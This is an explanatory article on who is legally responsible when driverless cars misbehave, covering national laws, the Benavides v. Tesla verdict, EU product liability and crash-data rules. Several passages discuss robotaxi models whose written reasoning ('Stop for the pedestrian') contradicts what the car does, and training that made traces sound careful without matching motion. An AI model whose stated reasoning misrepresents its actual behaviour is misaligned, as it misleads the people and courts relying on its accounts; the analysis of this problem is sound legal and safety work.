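Before allowing driverless cars, many countries outside the United States had to deal with the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Article 34 *bis*, in force since July 2022, deems this requirement satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical rules and domestic law on its operation. This provision applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle meets. It lets a country allow driverless cars but does not specify who takes over the driver's responsibilities.

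Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be authorized as self-driving, and each authorized vehicle has an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, that is responsible for how it drives. If the vehicle needs a person who can take over, that person is the "user-in-charge". While the system is driving, the user-in-charge is immune from prosecution for how the vehicle drives, including for speeding. Users-in-charge keep other duties, such as having insurance, and lose the immunity if they don't take over within the time allowed after a proper request.

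A robotaxi has no user-in-charge, so it needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys and respond to problems such as a breakdown. The self-driving entity remains responsible for the driving. The Act lets a regulator take action against this company rather than treating it as a person who can commit careless driving. The Act also makes it a crime to give false safety information or to withhold safety information, and senior managers can be liable. Most of this is not yet in force. In June 2025, the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services under separate permits from spring 2026.

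German law divides the job differently. In cars with someone at the wheel, the person who activates the automation remains the driver, even while not steering. For driverless vehicles in approved areas, a 2021 law created the "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch the vehicle off and approve a maneuver it proposes. A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have an engineering or similar technical qualification and a driver's license. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously and does not count as its driver. The vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, must maintain it and make sure someone performs the supervisor's duties. The manufacturer has separate duties, including proving that the vehicle's electronics are secure.

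China's national road traffic law was written for human drivers, and cities have filled in much of what it leaves out. Shenzhen's regulations, in force since August 2022, are the clearest. If a vehicle with a driver breaks a traffic law, police deal with the driver. If a fully automated vehicle breaks one with no driver, they deal with its owner or manager, but don't impose the penalty points that human drivers receive. The owner or manager also pays first for harm the vehicle is responsible for, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the crash. Beijing has had its own regulations since April 2025, so a company that operates in several cities has to check the rules in each.

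| Place | Who has the driver's role when nobody is at the wheel | Who answers for a traffic violation |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The driving system | The vehicle's owner |
| Texas | The owner of the driving system, for traffic law only | The owner of the driving system |
| California | Whoever causes the system to engage (the "operator") | The manufacturer, through a notice |
| US trucks, under the BUILD America 250 Act (not law) | The manufacturer | The bill would not settle liability |
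| Britain, under the 2024 Act (mostly not in force) | The self-driving entity, with a licensed operator for oversight | The self-driving entity or the operator, depending on whose duty failed |
| Germany | No single party | Whoever breached their own duty as keeper, supervisor or manufacturer |
| Shenzhen | The owner or manager | The owner or manager |

### One crosswalk in three places

Suppose the invented robotaxi writes "Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then drives through at 25 mph. The pedestrian jumps back unhurt. The car sends no request for help, and nobody at the company is watching.

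In California, an officer who sees a driverless car fail to yield can issue a notice to the manufacturer, which has to pass it to the DMV. The passenger does not receive a notice. The company can contest the notice, but the reasoning recorded in its log wouldn't be a defense, because the alleged violation is that the car did not yield. If no officer saw the violation, there is no notice, although the company may have to report the violation itself.

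In Britain, once the Act is fully in force, the same maneuver would count as a traffic infraction, because it would be an offense if a person were in control. The regulator could investigate the self-driving entity. The licensed operator would have a good defense if its staff had received no warning, but a poor one if they had ignored an alert from the car. Neither the passenger nor a remote worker would face prosecution for careless driving.

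In Germany, the vehicle itself has to comply with the rules addressed to drivers, so its failure to yield would call its approval into question. A human driver would have been fined for that failure, but here it is harder to find anybody to fine. The supervisor had no duty to watch continuously and received no signal, the keeper may have maintained the car perfectly, and the manufacturer may have followed every step of the approval process. If the car had hit the pedestrian, the keeper would still have to pay damages, because German law makes keepers liable for harm without proof of fault.

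The written "stop" does not affect who is initially responsible in any of these places. Initial responsibility depends on what the vehicle did and which company or person had a duty connected with it. This makes the rules easy to apply, but they can assign responsibility without a finding that anyone behaved badly.

### A computer driver with a human's duty of care

William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman would judge the car's behavior directly. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that state legislatures recognize a "computer driver" with the same duty of care as a human driver. If the computer drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, its manufacturer would be responsible for the negligence. The computer would not become a legal person or need money of its own.

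The proposal is attractive mainly because it keeps the legal question simple. In a typical design-defect lawsuit, the injured person's lawyers may need experts to show what was wrong with the software and how the company could have designed it better. Under the proposal, a jury could instead ask whether a careful person would have stopped for the pedestrian. Nobody would have to establish whether the fault lay in the car's detection, its reasoning text or its trajectory. This is a considerable advantage with a VLA model, because even its developers may struggle to find the cause.

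Widen and Koopman's approach also gives a different result from simply calling the company the driver. A court that treated the company as the driver could judge it by how carefully it tested and released its software, and a careful company might not be negligent even though its car drove through an occupied crosswalk. Widen and Koopman compare the car's maneuver with a human driver's, so careful testing would not excuse the maneuver.

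One objection is that a human standard is too low for a machine. If a child runs out from between parked cars half a second before impact, even a careful person would hit her. A computer might have braked in time, yet a court applying the human standard would find no negligence. Widen and Koopman respond that their standard is a minimum and that victims could still sue over defective products. This is a reasonable answer, although a victim who did so would again need experts.

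Manufacturers have the opposite worry, that courts will punish them for individual mistakes even if their fleet is much safer than human drivers. But a human driver with a perfect record is still liable after running a red light and hurting someone. A safer fleet also has fewer crashes to be liable for. The human standard is harder to apply when a machine's mistake has no human equivalent, such as stopping for a harmless shadow. A jury can still ask whether stopping there was careless, but it can't imagine a careful person in the same position with the same information.

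The proposal also has to address cars that a person and a computer take turns driving. In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles*, Widen and Koopman argue that a person should not become responsible the instant a car signals for help, and suggest a grace period of about ten seconds. Ten seconds would have been too short for the slowest drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

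Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) introduced the philosophical problem of machines whose actions nobody can fairly be blamed for, well before robotaxis carried passengers. His premise is that we can hold people responsible for a machine's action only if they know enough about how it will behave and can control it. The programmer of a conventional program meets that condition because they wrote its rules. A learning machine keeps changing its behavior in response to examples and experience, so neither its maker nor its user can predict everything it will do. If they lack the necessary knowledge and control, it is unjust to blame them. The machine isn't a proper target for blame either, so nobody can fairly be held responsible.

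Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He considers whether the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine could be held responsible when a robot does something that would be a war crime if a human did it. The programmer may have warned that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less the officer controls its choice of target. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in the relevant way. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because fighting justly requires that somebody can be held responsible for deaths.

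Matthias's argument is harder to apply to robotaxis than it first appears, because a company can control the risk of mistakes even if it can't control each maneuver. He describes the technology well, since no engineer writes a rule that turns the word "stop" into braking. But if a company's cars contradict their text in 80 of every 10,000 crosswalk encounters, it can expect about 8,000 contradictions in a million encounters, without knowing where any of them will occur. It can then decide whether that rate is acceptable, investigate the dangerous cases, or keep the cars away from crosswalks until it has fixed them.

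Sven Nyholm argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) that a self-driving car acts as part of a collaboration with the people who set its goals, supervise it and update it, and that these people remain responsible, much as a manager does after delegating a task. Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He points out that responsibility includes practices besides blame, such as demanding an explanation and requiring someone to make changes, and that these can still be directed at someone. For example, California's notices require the manufacturer to respond without proof that anyone there did wrong.

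Another solution is for all users to share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin suggest this in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015). They argue that it would be unfair to blame an individual user for a crash the user could not prevent, but that all users together impose a risk on others. Sharing the cost would pay for harm but do little to make the software safer, unless the cost also affected the manufacturer.

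John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) identifies the part of the problem that these solutions do not remove. People often want someone who deserves punishment to receive it, but after some robot accidents there may be nobody who does. The German version of the crosswalk case seems to be one of these, if everyone involved did their job. This gap is smaller than the one Matthias described, because victims can still get compensation and a regulator can still stop the fleet. But people who want someone punished may settle on whichever employee was closest.

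The gap is also easy to exaggerate in a company's favor. After the crash in Tempe, investigators found specific people's decisions about delayed braking and the removal of the second operator, even though nobody had seemed responsible for the software's behavior. An investigation has to rule out decisions like these before anyone can say that nobody is at fault.

### Could a written "stop" show what the driver knew?

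If a human driver said "I'll stop for her" and then accelerated into the pedestrian, the remark would be damaging evidence because it would show that the driver had seen her. The driver might still have pressed the wrong pedal by mistake.

The same words in a robotaxi's log are much weaker evidence for that inference, because the car's path may not depend on its text. They may show that the cameras had captured enough to identify a pedestrian, but not that the part computing the path had taken her into account, let alone that anything in the car understood the danger and went ahead.

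A further problem arises when the driver is a company, because American courts attribute knowledge to companies mainly through their employees and other human agents. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. On that view, if a car generates a sentence half a second before a collision, the company does not "know" its content at the time, because no person has read it. A court could decide otherwise, but it would have to explain why a machine's output should count as the company's knowledge.

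Many cases don't require proof of a state of mind. A car can fail to yield without anyone intending it to, and a jury can judge from the video whether its driving was careless. Knowledge matters most for serious criminal charges and for punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. Recklessness, for instance, generally means knowing about a serious and unjustifiable risk and ignoring it.

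To prove what a company knew, its staff's response to the traces matters more than the content of any single trace. Suppose engineers find 80 cases in which the trace read "stop" but the car drove on, report that some pedestrians were in danger, and recommend delaying an update. A manager then releases the update without a fix, and one of the cars hits someone. The engineers' report and the manager's decision would be evidence of knowledge even if the car in the crash had produced no trace. A company's guilt usually lies in what its staff did rather than in how the car drove, as in Cruise's case. Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000. The report omitted that a Cruise robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet.

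If reading the logs can give a company knowledge, it might prefer not to read them. The doctrine of willful blindness partly addresses this by preventing people from avoiding guilt by deliberately not confirming what they strongly suspect. A duty to read the logs would be more reliable. The reporting categories that Inside Global Tech lists for California include system failures, immobilized vehicles, collisions and traffic violations, but not contradictions between a car's stated reasoning and its motion. A company there could have thousands of these contradictions in its logs without having to count them.

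## Who pays after a crash, and what does the recorded reasoning prove?

In Britain and Germany, an insurer can pay the victim of a driverless crash without anyone establishing why the software acted as it did. In the United States, the victim usually has to prove that somebody was careless or that the car was defective. New European Union rules make a defect easier to prove. A single reasoning trace is weak evidence of why a car moved as it did. A record of many contradictions between a car's stated reasoning and its movements could be more useful, because it might show that the maker released an unsafe design. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of evidence.

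### How an injured pedestrian gets paid

Suppose the invented robotaxi writes "Stop for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", drives on, and this time breaks her leg. What she has to prove depends on where she is and whom she claims against:

| Route | Who pays her | What she has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | The careless person or company | Carelessness that caused the injury |
| Product liability (US) | Usually the maker | A defect that caused the injury |
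| Keeper's liability (Germany) | The keeper's insurer | That the operation of the car injured her |
| Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 (Britain) | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself |

In a negligence claim, the careless act could be the driving itself, if the court treats the company as the driver. It could also be an earlier human decision, such as releasing an update that had done badly in tests.

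American product liability law recognizes three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item differ from the maker's own design, as when a car receives a corrupted copy of the software. A design defect is present in every copy. A failure to warn omits information people need to use the product safely. A planner that contradicts its reasoning trace usually falls under design defects, because every car in the fleet runs the same network. A car's departure from the trace is not a manufacturing defect, because the trace is an output of the design, not a specification for the car.

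In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even if nobody did anything wrong, except in cases of force majeure, such as an extraordinary natural event. A software error would not count as force majeure. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's compulsory insurance. For deaths and injuries, the law limits this liability to €10 million per accident when an automated system was driving, twice the usual limit. She would have to sue on another ground, such as negligence, to recover more.

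Britain's 2018 Act makes the insurer pay first and then lets it recover the money from whoever was responsible, which could be the maker. The Act covers only vehicles that the government has recognized as self-driving, and the insurer can pay less if the victim's own carelessness contributed. Someone still has to show that the car was driving itself and caused the accident, but the victim does not need an expert on neural networks. The insurer can afford to hire one if it thinks the software was defective and wants to recover its money from the maker.

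Passengers can have fewer options than pedestrians, because a ride contract may require private arbitration. Smith argues that such clauses keep the public from learning about widespread problems. The clauses could also delay court rulings on reasoning traces, since arbitration sets no public precedent.

### Benavides v. Tesla

The most prominent American verdict against a maker of driving software concerned driver assistance, so a person was responsible for watching the road. The facts of the case come mainly from the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), in which the US District Court for the Southern District of Florida decided what could go to trial.

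On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot steering. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62. About 66 seconds before the crash, the dashboard displayed a message that the cruise control would not brake. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-intersection, where the car passed a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it, killing her and seriously injuring him.

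McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. Tesla argued that he alone caused the crash. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that blaming the driver had worked in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking. Benavides was the first such trial in which the victims were outside the Tesla.

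Their lawyers argued that Tesla had made McGee's inattention more likely. The owner's manual restricted Autopilot's steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a rural two-lane road. In the three months he owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often got around this by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and switching Autopilot on again. The victims' experts pointed out that General Motors already restricted its comparable system to suitable roads. According to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, the victims said the car lacked such a restriction, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane.

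According to Midpage's summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025), Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation but sent the claims of design defect and failure to warn to a jury.

One dispute closely resembles the problem of a car that records "stop" in its reasoning but does not stop. Before the crash, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, yet it gave no audible warning and did not apply its emergency brakes. Mary Cummings, the victims' expert, argued that the car had malfunctioned because it detected these correctly and still did not brake. Tesla replied that nobody had explained how detection would lead to action in that model, and that it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the braking or the braking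 had failed independently. The case went to trial with that question unresolved because the judge found enough evidence that other design choices, including poor driver monitoring, had contributed to the crash.

The lawyers also fought over the crash data. Smith recounts that Tesla insisted for years that it did not have key records of the crash. An independent computer expert then recovered them from a module in the car, and Tesla acknowledged that a copy of this "collision snapshot" was on its servers. In its motion after the verdict, Tesla (2025) objected that accusations of a coverup had inflamed the jury and were irrelevant to whether the car was defective. The objection is partly reasonable, since a company can mishandle the records of a well-designed car. But the jury needed reliable records to judge the design, and the victims could not have obtained them without help.

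In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. In February 2026, Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

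Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Its strongest precedent against punitive damages may be *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision in which a Florida appeals court rejected such damages in another fatal Autopilot crash. Tesla also argues that Florida limits punitive damages to three times the compensation it has to pay, or about $128 million. Tripling the full $129 million would set the limit at $387 million, so the outcome depends partly on which amount the court triples. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least apply the lower limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

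The victims' side answered in September (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On November 9, Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

If the verdict survives, it will show that a maker can share responsibility even when a negligent person was supposed to be supervising. In a robotaxi without a supervisor, the maker could not use Tesla's main defense. But victims would find it harder to use some of their best evidence from Benavides, such as the 23 lockouts, because a robotaxi has no inattentive driver to manage.

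### What the new European rules change

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) addresses several of the difficulties in Benavides. It covers products that first reach the market or enter service from December 9, 2026, and member states must turn it into national law by that date. Germany published its law in October, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

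The directive treats software as a product. It also counts a company as a manufacturer if it develops a product for its own use, so a robotaxi company cannot avoid the rules by not selling its cars. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's recitals, introductory text that helps courts interpret it, also address learned behavior. In the version published by the Council of the European Union, they state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior should remain liable for any harm that behavior causes.

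Under the directive, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the victim has shown that the claim is plausible. The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- The maker does not disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use.

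The rules also help victims who receive the evidence but cannot make sense of it. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it probably caused the injury, depending on which is hard to prove. Under the recitals, a victim in a case about an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

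The injured pedestrian could start with a video of the car driving into an occupied crosswalk. A court might consider this an obvious malfunction, although the recitals' example, a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, is much clearer than a traffic accident. If the court was unsure, it could order the maker to hand over its logs. Under the recitals, the maker may also have to compile or classify existing evidence, so a court could probably require a count of similar contradictions across the fleet. It is less clear whether the court could make the maker run new experiments on the model.

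In Germany, the court can also order suppliers and public authorities to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). An independent expert may examine source code and training data and show the results to the victim's lawyers, but not to the victim. Disclosure by suppliers could matter a great deal when one company supplies the driving model and another runs the cars.

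Unlike Florida law, the directive does not let a maker pay a victim less because a third party, such as McGee, was also at fault. If these rules had applied in Benavides and a court had found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation and could then have made a claim against McGee under national law. The directive provides no punitive damages, so the total might still have been far smaller than the actual award.

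A maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. That would be hard to prove for contradictions between a vehicle's written reasoning and its motion, because researchers have been publishing measurements of them. The maker also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale if its own software update caused it.

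Cars that reached the market earlier remain under the old rules at first. Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* explains that a substantial change can later bring them under the new ones. A bug fix probably would not count. Replacing a conventional planner with a VLA model might, if the maker's original risk assessment had not foreseen the change and it created new hazards. Britain is only considering similar rules. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that a consultation on treating software and AI as products runs until January 14, 2027.

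### What a car has to record

None of the main recording rules for cars mentions reasoning text:

| Rule | What the car or its keeper must record |
|---|---|
| US rule on event data recorders | Speed, accelerator and brake use, and other basic data just before a crash, if the carmaker fits a recorder |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | When the automated system switches on or off, requests a takeover, or starts an emergency or minimal-risk maneuver |
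| German law for Level 3 and similar cars | Time and position when control changes between person and system, when the system requests a takeover, or when it has a fault |
| German law for driverless vehicles | Position, speed, acceleration, software status, weather, outside commands and other data, in accidents, near misses and some other events |
| California Vehicle Code | Sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision |

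Event data recorders developed from the devices that trigger airbags. The US rule has traditionally required five seconds of data before a crash, and in December 2024 NHTSA extended this to 20 seconds for future vehicles. This data would show that the hypothetical robotaxi was traveling at 25 mph and did not brake, but not whether its software had detected anyone.

The UN regulation requires a separate data storage system for automated driving, mainly to establish whether the person or the system was driving. This can decide a British insurance claim, but it cannot show why the vehicle made a particular maneuver. Germany has a similar rule for cars with a person at the wheel. The data there is kept for six months, or three years after an accident, and people with legal claims can obtain what they need.

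German law requires more data from driverless vehicles, and the item on its list closest to a reasoning trace is "system monitoring data". A court could read that phrase broadly enough to include the trace, but the legislators gave software status as their example. California's rule, which requires sensor data to be kept for three years, is more useful for testing a trace, because an expert with the right software could rerun the model on the recorded images.

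Some models write reasons only when needed, or never, so there is sometimes no trace to store. A rule that required carmakers to keep all reasoning traces would therefore place the greatest burden on those whose models write the most, unless it also required models to write their reasons.

A company that has a trace cannot simply delete it after a crash. American courts can penalize a company for losing electronic evidence it should have kept for an expected lawsuit, although the harshest penalties require an intent to deprive the other side of it. Under the EU directive, a court would presume the product defective if the company withheld a trace it had been ordered to disclose. The recitals also mention a presumption where a product lacks legally required logging equipment, but that would not help the pedestrian obtain a trace, because no rule in the table requires one.

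### Does the log show that the car "knew"?

Suppose the pedestrian's lawyers obtain the trace and make this argument:

1. The log mentions a pedestrian in the crosswalk.
2. The log describes what produced the car's motion.
3. So the system knew she was there and drove into her anyway.

The lawyers can easily confirm that the log mentions the pedestrian. They would still need to compare the time of the sentence with the video, because a car that replans ten times a second may have written it too late to stop. They would also need to check that the sentence refers to this pedestrian, because a model that has seen many crosswalks in training might write "pedestrian" when it has detected only the crosswalk.

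The claim that the log describes what caused the car's motion is much weaker, and in this crash the log is evidence against it. If the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian" had controlled the car, the car would have stopped. Something else must have produced the path, or at least overrode the sentence. If the lawyers use the contradiction to prove that the car acted against its text, they cannot also assume that the text explains what the car did.

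The claim could be true in a different crash. If a model writes "The road is clear, accelerate" and the car hits somebody, the false sentence may have contributed. But when researchers rewrote such sentences, some models' paths changed with the meaning and others' hardly did. To test whether the sentence contributed, an expert would have to repeat that experiment with the car's software version and the images from the crash.

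Without that link between text and motion, we can't conclude that the system knew. The trace can still help the pedestrian show that the cameras had captured enough to identify her in time. That would weaken a defense that a parked van hid her, and would support her argument that a better-designed vehicle could have stopped. The detections in Benavides supported a similar argument.

To win punitive damages in Florida, she would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which means a conscious disregard for people's safety. In Benavides, the lawyers focused on what people at Tesla knew, and those people had reports of earlier accidents. A sentence that no employee read before the crash is much weaker evidence of what employees knew than such reports are.

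American evidence rules would probably not exclude the trace as hearsay, since courts have generally limited hearsay to statements by people. Lawyers who offer it would have to show that the trace is genuine and that the system producing it is accurate for that use. Time stamps and software records could establish that the car produced a given sentence, but not that the sentence explains how the car moved. A judge might also restrict how the trace is used, because jurors could easily read "Stop for the pedestrian" as a confession.

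### Is a planner that ignores its own text defective?

The pedestrian's stronger argument is that the maker should not have released a planner that departed from its stated plan when a workable check could have caught the dangerous departures. This argument does not depend on what the car had detected.

Florida's two tests for design defects, which the district court set out in Benavides, show what she would need to prove. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Most people expect a robotaxi to stop for someone in a crosswalk, whether or not it writes anything. A company that displays "Stopping for pedestrian" on a passenger's screen makes that expectation even easier to prove. Under the EU directive, courts should similarly consider a product's presentation.

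Under the risk-utility test, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The pedestrian would need an expert to show that the check was feasible and would have prevented this crash. Showing that the text and the path disagreed would not be enough, because the path is sometimes the better of the two.

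The maker's best reply is that the check would raise false alarms. The US Chamber of Commerce makes the same argument in Benavides, because a car that brakes automatically for hazards outside its lane would also brake for phantom threats, and the car behind might hit it. This objection is serious for a check that looks for contradictions between text and motion, since the best monitor tested so far raised more false alarms than correct alarms.

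Whether a check makes a car safer depends on how many injuries it prevents and causes, not on how many of its alarms are false. Suppose a check would prevent ten injuries to pedestrians over 100 million miles, while its needless braking would cause four injuries in rear-end crashes. Leaving the check out would then result in six more injuries, even if most of its alarms were false. If the needless braking caused 15 injuries instead, leaving the check out would be safer.

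Before giving the check any control over the car, a maker can investigate whether it would raise too many false alarms. The maker can run the check in the background, count the alarms, and use simulation to estimate what would have happened if the car had responded. If the maker never tried this, a jury may give little weight to its prediction that false alarms would be too frequent.

The pedestrian's case is even stronger if she bases it on checks the maker could have run before release. An engineer can compare recorded text and trajectories overnight, when a delay of four seconds per plan doesn't matter and a false alarm takes up only some staff time. If this comparison would have revealed repeated failures to stop at crosswalks, the maker could have retrained the model or kept the cars away from those streets. This argument might support a negligence claim as well as a design claim, because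 it concerns how carefully the company tested the cars.

Retraining is also a possible alternative design, since Commit2Drive's planner learned to follow its stated speed decisions almost every time. A maker could fairly reply that following stated decisions prevents few crashes when those decisions are unreliable. But the pedestrian would have a good answer if the car had written "stop", because a planner that followed that decision would probably have stopped.

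Both sides would also argue about which date to judge the car by. Florida judges a design by the technical knowledge available when the maker built the product, so a monitor that researchers described in 2026 is weak evidence against the design of a car built in 2023. It is less clear which date applies to software that the maker updates every month. The EU directive is clearer because it takes into account how long the maker keeps control of the product. It also prevents a victim from proving a defect merely by showing that the maker later released something better.

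### When the maker offers a reassuring trace

A manufacturer might offer a car's recorded reasoning as evidence in its own defense. Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist, and its log contains the line "Slow down and leave extra room for the cyclist". The company presents this as proof that the car was driving carefully and that the cyclist swerved.

The company would then need to prove that the recorded reasoning was linked to how the car moved, which the pedestrian's lawyers could not assume either. The speed and position records show whether the car slowed down and how much room it left, so they are better evidence than the recorded sentence, whether or not the two agree.

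Training can also make a trace sound careful without making it match the vehicle's motion, as NVIDIA found when it rewarded a model only for the quality of its reasoning. An unusually sensible explanation may therefore reflect how well the model learned to write explanations. A court should be equally cautious if the company asks the model after the crash why it turned. The answer is a new output, which the model may produce from the same images without recovering anything about the original decision.

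The company also has an advantage because it can choose which traces to present. A car that replans ten times a second could produce 50 traces in the last five seconds before the crash, and the company might pick the most reassuring one. The cyclist's lawyers should ask for all of them, along with the planned trajectories, the sensor data and the software version. They should also ask how often cars in the fleet produced a similar sentence and then failed to leave room. If that happened in 300 of 1,000 comparable encounters, the sentence would be poor evidence that the car left room this time.

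Benavides remains the closest case, although its records contained detected objects rather than written reasons. It went to a jury while the experts still disagreed about why the car had not braked after detecting the Tahoe. A court could likewise let jurors decide whether a design was unsafe without first deciding what a reasoning trace meant.

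## What do regulators do when a driverless fleet does not behave as its maker said?

American regulators mostly act after a fleet has misbehaved. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA then investigates complaints and crashes and oversees recalls. Britain, the European Union and new United Nations rules require official approval before use. In both systems, regulators respond mainly to what the cars do on the road, and no rule requires a company to report that a car's reasoning trace contradicted its trajectory. The public records of the best-known cases show that cars did not behave as their companies had promised, but none shows a contradiction of this kind.

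### Self-certification and the Cybercab

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets these standards and can put it on the road without NHTSA's approval, though NHTSA may check the vehicle or the paperwork later. No standard covers how well an automated driving system drives, so a robotaxi that passes stopped school buses can still have a valid certificate.

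Certification becomes harder when a car lacks the equipment that the standards describe. On September 3, 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. The agency opened an audit that day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will consider how far Tesla's certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

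Tesla could have asked for an exemption instead. NHTSA can allow a manufacturer to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year without required equipment, and it granted Zoox such an exemption in July, according to Mint's *Tesla Cybercab under federal scrutiny as NHTSA questions certification*. Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, has said the limit would not apply to the Cybercab. In Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors*, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, replies that no reasonable interpretation of the standards lets the car comply.

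Brooks has a good argument, because in June NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for manual brake pedals in certain self-driving vehicles, which would hardly be necessary if the requirement did not apply to them. But Tesla has not published its legal reasoning, and a court might read the standards differently from the agency. The audit has not stopped Tesla from expanding, and its Cybercabs began carrying the public in Dallas in November.

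NHTSA has begun eight rulemakings over the past year, including ones on brake pedals, wipers, lighting and mirrors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026). The existing standards apply until NHTSA finishes. The changes would make it easier to certify a car without a steering wheel, but they would not require a test of how the car drives.

### Approval before use

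In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, and the approval holds in every member state. EU rules from 2022 extended this to fully automated driving systems, at first only for small production runs. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also requires prior authorization, and aims for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

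On June 24, 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case and a safety management system, a company's procedures for finding and controlling hazards. The driving system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must also monitor their vehicles after deployment, report on how they perform, and equip them to store safety-relevant data.

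The forum adopted the same rules under two treaties, with different effects. AFP's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that countries in a 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, so a manufacturer approved in one country can sell in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted for the rules under a 1998 agreement that has no such recognition. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) noted before the vote that each country in the 1998 agreement implements the rules through its own regulatory process. The American vote therefore changes nothing for Waymo or Tesla until NHTSA writes its own rule.

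The version for the 1958 agreement is probably not in force yet. A UN official told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027, but WAM reported that it would do so about a month after adoption. The January date is more plausible because the 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation.

| | United States | European Union | Britain (2024 Act, mostly not in force) |
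|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that a vehicle can enter service | The manufacturer, subject to any state permit | A national authority | The government |
| What the decision covers | Equipment and crash protection | The vehicle, its driving system and the maker's safety management | Whether the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally |
| What can follow if it drives badly | Investigation, recall, state restrictions | Required corrections or loss of approval | Fines, required corrections or loss of authorization |

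### How a software recall works

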